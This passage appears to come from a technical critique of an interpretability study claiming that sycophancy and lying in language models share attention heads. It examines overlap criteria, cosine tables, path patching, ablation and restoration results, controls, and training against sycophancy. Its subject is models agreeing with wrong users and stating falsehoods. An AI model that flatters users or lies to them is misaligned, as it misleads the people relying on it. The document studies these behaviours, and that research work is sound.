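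| Arrangement | Head | Attention to previous token | Gain for process 1 | Gain for process 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised | 1 | 60% | 1 | 0 |
| Specialised | 2 | 20% | 0 | 1 |
| Mixed | 1 | 80% | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Mixed | 2 | 0% | 0.25 | 0.75 |

In the mixed arrangement, process 1 gets 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6 of its update from the previous token and process 2 gets 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2, as in the specialised arrangement. Both heads now serve both processes, so the two sets of heads overlap completely. Yet changing process 1 still does not affect the update for process 2.

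Artificial sequences can't show how often this happens in language models, but *Beyond Components* (2025) offers some evidence that it does happen. The researchers split heads and MLPs into orthogonal directions on standard tasks, including the indirect-object task, and found independent computations superposed within a single head.

### Four criteria and one filter

Pandey recognises that overlap alone is not enough, and requires a head to meet four criteria before it counts as part of the shared circuit:

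1. It is in the top K by write-norm for both tasks, measured on different questions.
2. It writes in similar directions for both tasks.
3. Activation patching or path patching confirms its causal role.
4. It matters to the model's behaviour. Pandey assesses this separately, because the 70B models fail one of the tests.

The sets used in the interventions contain 13 heads in Gemma-2-2B, 24 in Mistral-7B, 25 in Qwen3-8B, 16 in Phi-4 and 51 in Llama-3.3-70B, exactly as many as meet the first criterion. If the other three criteria also filtered individual heads, we would expect the final circuit to be smaller than the plain overlap in at least some models.

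Every head in the set may also have met the other criteria, but Pandey can't have checked this in the larger models, because the comparison of directions left out Llama-3.3-70B and head-by-head patching stopped at 8 billion parameters. In practice, Pandey's "shared circuit" is the set of heads in both top-K lists, and Pandey applies the other criteria to that set as a whole.

A set of heads can pass a test as a group even if most of them contribute nothing. Pandey ablated every attention head in Gemma-2-2B and then restored the 13 shared heads in order of importance. Restoring the first two was enough to bring sycophancy back to its normal rate. The other 11 may matter in some other way, but a successful test of all 13 together is not evidence that they do.

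### What the shared heads write

To compare directions, let $\delta_h^{\text{syc}}$ and $\delta_h^{\text{lie}}$ be the differences between head *h*'s mean write vectors on positive and negative prompts in the two tasks. Write-norm uses only their lengths. Their cosine is

$$\cos_h = \frac{\delta_h^{\text{syc}}\cdot\delta_h^{\text{lie}}}{\lVert\delta_h^{\text{syc}}\rVert\,\lVert\delta_h^{\text{lie}}\rVert}$$

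and equals 1 if the head writes in the same direction for both tasks, 0 if the directions are perpendicular, and −1 if they are opposite. Pandey's second criterion describes this calculation differently, with each vector first projected onto the overall direction for its task. Taken literally, that would give every head the same cosine apart from its sign, because all the projected vectors would lie along the same two lines. The published values differ from head to head, so they presumably come from the unprojected vectors.

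The table shows these cosines for the 20 most important heads in each model, along with the cosine between the two tasks' directions in the whole residual stream. The last column gives the whole-stream cosine that 5% of random relabellings exceeded.

| Model | Mean over 20 heads | Heads above 0.5 | Range | Whole stream | Random relabelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.81 | 20 | 0.59 to 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.50 |
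| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.55 | 13 | −0.07 to 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.49 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.44 | 7 | −0.18 to 0.77 | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.43 | 8 | −0.27 to 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.30 |
| Phi-4 | 0.56 | 15 | −0.13 to 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.52 | 10 | −0.03 to 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.44 |

The evidence is again strongest for Gemma-2-2B. All 20 heads write in similar directions, which is good evidence that they carry much the same signal in both tasks. The evidence for the other models is less clear. The square of a cosine gives the share of one vector's squared length that lies along the other. This share is 66% at Gemma's mean cosine of 0.81, but only 19% at Llama-3.1-8B's mean of 0.44.

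The high values in the last column are another reason for caution. Two random directions in thousands of dimensions would be almost perpendicular, but relabelled data often produced cosines of 0.3 or more, probably because the activations vary mostly along a few directions whatever the labels. The same could be true of single heads. The second criterion requires a head's cosine to be well above a permutation null, but Pandey doesn't report a null for the heads.

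Five of the six models also have at least one negative cosine among the top 20 heads, although Pandey counts only three such models in the caption. A cosine of −0.03 means that the head's outputs on the two tasks are effectively perpendicular, but −0.27 means that part of what the head writes reverses between the tasks. Pandey acknowledges this variation and claims only that the set of heads is shared, not that every head in it writes the same thing.

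Pandey also found that the top shared heads in Gemma-2-2B attend mostly to punctuation, parts of the chat template and words such as "Am" and "correct", regardless of whether the proposed answer is right. Pandey concludes that the value vectors at those positions already contain the information about correctness. If so, earlier components detected the error, and the shared heads only move the result to the end of the prompt.

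### Opinions use the same heads differently

Pandey's opinion task shows that heads can overlap without a common signal. In Qwen3-8B, nearly all the heads shared by sycophancy and factual lying also ranked highly for opinions. But in every model tested, the absolute cosine between the opinion direction and the factual-correctness direction was below 0.14. Anyone who looked only at the overlap would have included opinions in the circuit.

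The opinion result shows that the heads can write something other than the "truth direction", which other researchers have used to separate true statements from false ones. Pandey takes this as evidence that the heads don't simply carry the truth direction, but that goes a little too far. The heads could still write it whenever the claim is factual, especially since Pandey constructs the lying direction the same way earlier researchers constructed the truth direction.

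Zeroing the heads common to all three tasks had small and inconsistent effects on opinion agreement. In Gemma-2-2B, it slightly increased the model's preference for agreeing, as measured by the logit difference. In Llama-3.3-70B, it lowered the agreement rate by 6.5 percentage points. Pandey therefore does not claim that these heads play a consistent role in opinion agreement.

### Connections between heads

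Two behaviours could use the same heads but connect them differently. Pandey checked this with path patching, which measures the effect of individual edges (routes from one head to another or from a head to the logits). In Gemma-2-2B, the effects of 275 edges on sycophancy correlated at 0.993 with their effects on factual lying. For the 216 edges common to all three factual contrasts, including instructed lying, the correlations ranged from 0.973 to 0.996. In Phi-4, the correlations ranged from 0.988 to 0.995, on sets of 38 to 229 edges.

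This is better evidence than head overlap because it takes account of the size and sign of each effect, but a few very large effects can produce a correlation this high. Suppose a fraction *p* of the edges has the same large effect *L* in both tasks, and every edge, large or not, also has a random effect in each task, with standard deviation *s* and no relation between the tasks. The correlation is then

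$$r = \frac{p(1-p)L^2}{p(1-p)L^2 + s^2}$$

With 10 large edges out of 275, *r* reaches 0.993 when *L* is about 64 times *s*. Effects could well be this uneven, since on the factual task in Gemma-2-2B, edges from shared heads restored on average 355 times as much of the difference between the two prompts as edges from other heads. The correlation may therefore mean that hundreds of edges behave alike, or only that the same ten dominate. Computing a rank correlation, or recomputing *r* without the largest edges, would distinguish these two cases.

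In Gemma-2-2B, instructed lying shares only 6 of its top 15 heads with sycophancy, yet the edge correlations involving it are above 0.97. This suggests that a few dominant edges produce the high correlations. Pandey gives no edge correlations for unrelated tasks, so we don't know how high they would be for any two questions with short answers.

The ratio between shared and other heads ranges from 3.6 to 2,248 across thirteen combinations of model and task. In Llama-3.3-70B, the same shared heads have a ratio of 6 for instructed lying, 1,732 for factual lying and 2,248 for sycophancy. These ratios depend heavily on how close the denominator is to zero. Write-norm also selects heads whose output differs most between the two prompts, and patching a head that writes nearly the same vector on both can't restore much. We would therefore expect a ratio above 1 from the selection alone.

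### Removing the shared heads

When Pandey zeroed the 13 shared heads in Gemma-2-2B, the model's agreement with wrong users rose from 28% to 81%, while its accuracy at judging facts went from 69% to 70%. Pandey concludes that the circuit "controls deference, not knowledge".

This is good evidence that the heads help Gemma resist a wrong user, but it points more to a difference between the two tasks than to a shared circuit. If the heads did the same necessary work in both tasks, removing them should damage both. Instead, removing them changed how Gemma objects to a user by 53 points and how it judges isolated statements by only one. The model may have a backup for judging isolated statements but not for objecting to a user, or the heads may carry the error signal in both tasks while only the objection depends on it.

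The two percentages also don't show whether zeroing the heads destroys the model's ability to distinguish right from wrong users or just makes it say "Yes" more often. Suppose the model says "Yes" whenever an internal score passes a threshold, and the scores for right and wrong answers follow two normal distributions of equal width. Raising agreement with wrong users from 28% to 81% then requires lowering the threshold by 1.46 standard deviations. If the model had agreed with 90% of right users, the same change would raise that to 99.7%, with no loss of information about who is right. Interpreting Pandey's result therefore requires the agreement rate for right users as well as wrong ones.

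The factual accuracy could hide a similar change. A model that correctly judges 60% of true statements and 78% of false ones scores 69% on a balanced test. If zeroing makes it favour "True", so that it correctly judges 80% of true statements and 60% of false ones, its score is 70%, almost the same as before, even though many of its answers have changed.

In Qwen3-8B, zeroing the 25 shared heads had the opposite effect, lowering agreement with wrong users by 61 points from a starting rate of 100%. Factual accuracy stayed at 50%, which is chance level if half the statements are true, so there was little accuracy to lose. Pandey writes that the circuit is "required for resisting user pressure", but in Qwen3-8B the shared heads seem to promote agreement. Shared heads can therefore have opposite effects in two models, even when each model's rankings for sycophancy and lying overlap heavily.

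### Restoring them

Restoring heads to an otherwise ablated model is harder to interpret. In Phi-4, which normally agreed with a wrong user on 1% of prompts, restoring a single shared head produced agreement on 41%. Pandey counts this as sufficiency and reports a peak faithfulness of 41 times the baseline, but a faithful circuit should reproduce the model's normal behaviour.

The restoration result also conflicts with the zeroing result in Gemma-2-2B. Removing the shared heads from the full model raised sycophancy, but so did restoring the best two to a model without attention, where sycophancy peaked at 1.8 times the normal rate. If the heads carried a simple "this is wrong" signal, restoring them should have reduced agreement. A model with nearly all its attention missing may be too abnormal for this test to show what a head does in ordinary use.

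Pandey ran a less disruptive test on three models by patching the shared heads with their outputs from correct-answer prompts. The figures below are percentages of the difference between the two kinds of prompt, with positive figures for changes in the expected direction.

| Model | Patching the shared heads | Patching random heads | Mean-ablating the shared heads | Mean-ablating random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
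| Mistral-7B | 19.4 | 1.0 | 12.9 | 0.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 13.1 | 0.7 | −5.2 | 0.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13.2 | −3.4 | −20.1 | −3.4 |

Pandey summarises the 70B results as sufficiency without necessity. "Sufficiency" here means that the shared heads restore about 13% of the difference, well above the result for random heads. The comparable figure for Wang and colleagues' circuit was 87%.

In Llama-3.3-70B, ablating the shared heads had an effect in the unexpected direction. It changed the measure by −20.1%, compared with −3.4% for random heads. The reported p-value of 1.0 seems to come from a one-sided test, which cannot detect an effect in that direction. Redundancy alone doesn't explain a reversal of this size, though it might explain a lack of effect.

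Jain and colleagues found directions in Gemma-2-9B that were sufficient but not necessary for sycophancy. They added the main directions for each of their three modes of sycophancy to a neutral run. This recovered 98% of the change in behaviour for flattery, 86% for warmth and 40% for conflict avoidance. Removing the same directions from runs that were already sycophantic had less than 7% of the effect of removing the whole layer. A strong enough push along a direction can change a reply even if the model normally produces that reply by another route. Successful patching therefore shows that a signal *can* affect the output, but an ablation is needed to show that the model depends on it.

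### Interventions that don't test the heads

Projection ablation, one of Pandey's main methods for the largest models, removes the sycophancy direction from the residual stream. It replaces each vector $x$ with $x - (x\cdot\hat{d})\,\hat{d}$, where $\hat{d}$ is the unit vector in that direction. This raised agreement with users who were wrong from 10.5% to 100% in Gemma-2-27B, and by 27 percentage points in Llama-3.3-70B.

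But this intervention removes the signal whether it came from a shared head, another head or an MLP, so it would give the same result if the top-K sets had no heads in common. Pandey nevertheless lists it as one of three interventions on the shared-head set.

Removing one task's direction and measuring the effect on the other task is a more direct test of a shared circuit. In Mistral-7B, removing the lying direction reduced sycophancy by 14%, but removing the sycophancy direction increased the gap between true and false statements to 1.11 times its original size. The link therefore ran only from lying to sycophancy. After the model was trained against sycophancy, the same removals reduced sycophancy by 22% and the gap by 18%.

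A circuit of heads also leaves out the MLPs, which are part of the mechanism. Pandey ablated 16 of them, one at a time, in Qwen2.5-72B. Fourteen changed the shared heads' output along the sycophancy direction, but the size of that change didn't predict the effect on the reply. For example, ablating the MLP in layer 78 moved the logit difference by 4.70 but the shared heads' output along that direction by only 0.36, so much of its effect must bypass the shared heads. This fits Li and Subramani's circuits, in which MLPs made up most of what different tasks had in common, while attention heads appeared mainly in the task-specific parts.

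### The norm-matched control

Removing a head might change the reply simply because the head's output is large. To control for this, Pandey replaces the shared heads with random heads whose output matrices, $W_O$, have the same norms. The table gives the resulting changes in the logit difference.

| Model | Shared heads | Norm-matched heads | Ordinary random heads | Shared minus matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
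| Gemma-2-2B | +3.91 | +0.61 | +0.22 | +3.30 |
| Mistral-7B | +0.45 | +0.31 | +0.01 | +0.15 |
| Qwen3-8B | −1.64 | −0.01 | −0.15 | −1.62 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | +8.47 | +2.98 | +0.73 | +5.49 |
| Phi-4 | +0.99 | −0.56 | – | +1.55 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +4.60 | +0.17 | +0.03 | +4.44 |

In all six models, the shared heads had a larger absolute effect than the matched heads. The difference is convincing in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.3-70B, but in Mistral-7B the matched heads reproduced about two thirds of the effect. For Qwen3-8B, Pandey gives a ratio of 117, mainly because the matched heads did almost nothing. The sign of the effect is also reversed in that model, which a comparison of absolute sizes hides.

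The control matches heads on the norm of $W_O$, which is the wrong quantity because write-norm also depends on the value vectors. Suppose two heads both have a $W_O$ of norm 10. If the mean value vector differs between the two sets of prompts by 0.5 for the first head and 0.01 for the second, their write-norms can be at most 5 and 0.1. The control still counts the heads as matched, even though the first was selected for a large difference and the second writes nearly the same vector on average for both sets.

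How to match the controls depends on the intervention. Patching replaces one write vector with another, so the controls should have write differences of similar length. Zeroing removes the whole vector, so the controls should have full write vectors of similar length. Pandey calls the experiment a patching control but defines the changes in the table as "zeroed" minus baseline, which suggests that the controls should be matched on the full write vector.

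A more informative comparison would use heads that rank highly for only one of the two tasks. In Phi-4, 24 of the top 40 heads for sycophancy are not in the top 40 for lying. These heads also have large write differences, so they can serve as a control for the size of the write difference. If the shared heads form a shared circuit, removing them should affect both tasks, while removing the sycophancy-only heads should mainly affect sycophancy.

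### Llama before and after further training

Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.3-70B are a useful test of whether overlap predicts behaviour, because Meta built both from the same base model.

| Measure | Llama-3.1-70B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with wrong users | 39% | 3.5% |
| Shared fraction of top heads | 79% | 71% |
| Rise in agreement after projection ablation | 10.5 points | 27 points |

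Sycophancy fell elevenfold, while the overlap fell by only 6 heads out of 72. Changing only the question dataset shifted the overlap in Llama-3.3 by almost as much, 4 heads. The two overlaps alone therefore give no indication that one model agreed with wrong users so much more often.

Overlap and sycophancy might still be related across different models. Pandey gives sycophancy rates for Phi-4, Qwen3-8B, the three Gemma 2 models and the two Llama 70B models. Across these seven, the rank correlation between sycophancy and the shared fraction is 0.75, using the 28% rate for Gemma-2-2B. If the two were unrelated, a correlation at least this strong in either direction would occur by chance about 7% of the time. The models also aren't independent, and the rates come from different experiments. The correlation is worth checking on more models, but it is too weak to support a prediction about any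 one of them.

Projection ablation does reveal a difference between the two Llamas. Removing the sycophancy direction raises Llama-3.3's agreement rate to 30.5%, not far below Llama-3.1's 39%. The change is also larger in log-odds (2.5, against 0.4 for Llama-3.1), so Llama-3.3's low starting rate doesn't explain it. Pandey describes further training as masking the circuit, but the results fit equally well with the newer model making better use of its error signal when it replies, and so losing more when that signal is removed.

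Pandey also trained two models against sycophancy with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which teaches a model to prefer one of two replies. Sycophancy fell from 28% to 2% in Mistral-7B and from 52% to 28% in Gemma-2-2B. Pandey then tested how well a probe trained to detect when users are wrong could detect false statements. Performance changed by at most 0.026 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, within the margin of 0.05 set in advance. This supports the view that a model can change how it responds to an error without changing how it represents the error. It also means that neither head overlap nor probe transfer reliably indicates how sycophantic a model is.

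### One mechanism or several

Unlike Pandey, Genadi and colleagues infer in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* that factual accuracy and resistance to pressure come from "related but distinct mechanisms". They base this on the limited overlap between the direction they found for sycophancy and known "truthful" directions.

Their experiments used conversations with Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B. The model first answered a question correctly, the user then expressed doubt ("I don't think that's right, are you sure?"), and the model either kept its answer or changed it. Probes on the residual stream of Gemma-3 distinguished the two outcomes with up to 99.6% accuracy. Adjusting selected attention heads along the probes' directions lowered the rate at which Llama-3.2 abandoned correct answers from 51.7% to 25.0%. In Gemma-3, the rate fell only from 40.7% to 34.4%.

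Pandey attributes the limited overlap to differences in prompt format and says that using identical templates for both tasks avoids the problem. But the wording is identical only within each task. Elsewhere in the paper, Pandey calls the templates "structurally distinct" to argue that the overlap is not an artefact of the wording.

A better explanation is that the two studies compare different things. Pandey compares wrong claims with right ones, regardless of how the model replies. Genadi and colleagues compare cases where the model gives in after a correct answer with cases where it holds firm. A model could use one signal to register an error and another to decide whether to yield to the user, and both studies' findings would then be correct. The heads may also differ, since those that Genadi and colleagues found attended to the user's doubt, while Pandey's top heads in Gemma-2-2B attended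 mostly to punctuation and template words.

Pandey also responds to Ying and colleagues, whose truth probes transferred poorly to sycophancy in chat models, scoring 0.59 to 0.62 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. Pandey's own probes, trained on sycophancy and tested on lying, scored 0.83 to 0.85 in three models and 0.61 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Pandey's explanation is that probes trained on the full residual stream pick up details specific to one task, while a simple difference of means isolates what the tasks share. But the appendix describes the successful probes as logistic regressions trained on the residual stream, which should transfer poorly if this explanation is right. The results may instead differ because of the prompts, the models or the direction of transfer.

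Factual and opinion sycophancy raise the same question. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* trained probes and steering vectors on one kind and tested them on the other. Some models represented the two in a more unified way, while others had more distinct representations that causally interfered with each other. Pandey found nearly perpendicular directions for opinions and factual errors in every model tested, but that comparison was between agreement on opinions and the *correctness* of factual claims, not between two kinds of sycophancy.

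Researchers could determine how many mechanisms there are by running both contrasts on the same model and questions. They would find the heads that distinguish wrong claims from right ones and the heads that distinguish giving in from holding firm, then ablate each group separately. If ablating the first group removed the model's ability to tell whether a user was right, while ablating the second changed only how often the model gave in, the model would have two mechanisms.

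Knowing what the heads do would also help. Bayat Makou and colleagues used both overlap and the heads' attention patterns to argue that Pythia models copy common and rare words by one mechanism. In Pythia 1.4B, all 25 heads that attended in the way expected of copying heads belonged to the core shared by most word bands. Nobody has yet given a comparable account of how the heads shared by sycophancy and lying work.
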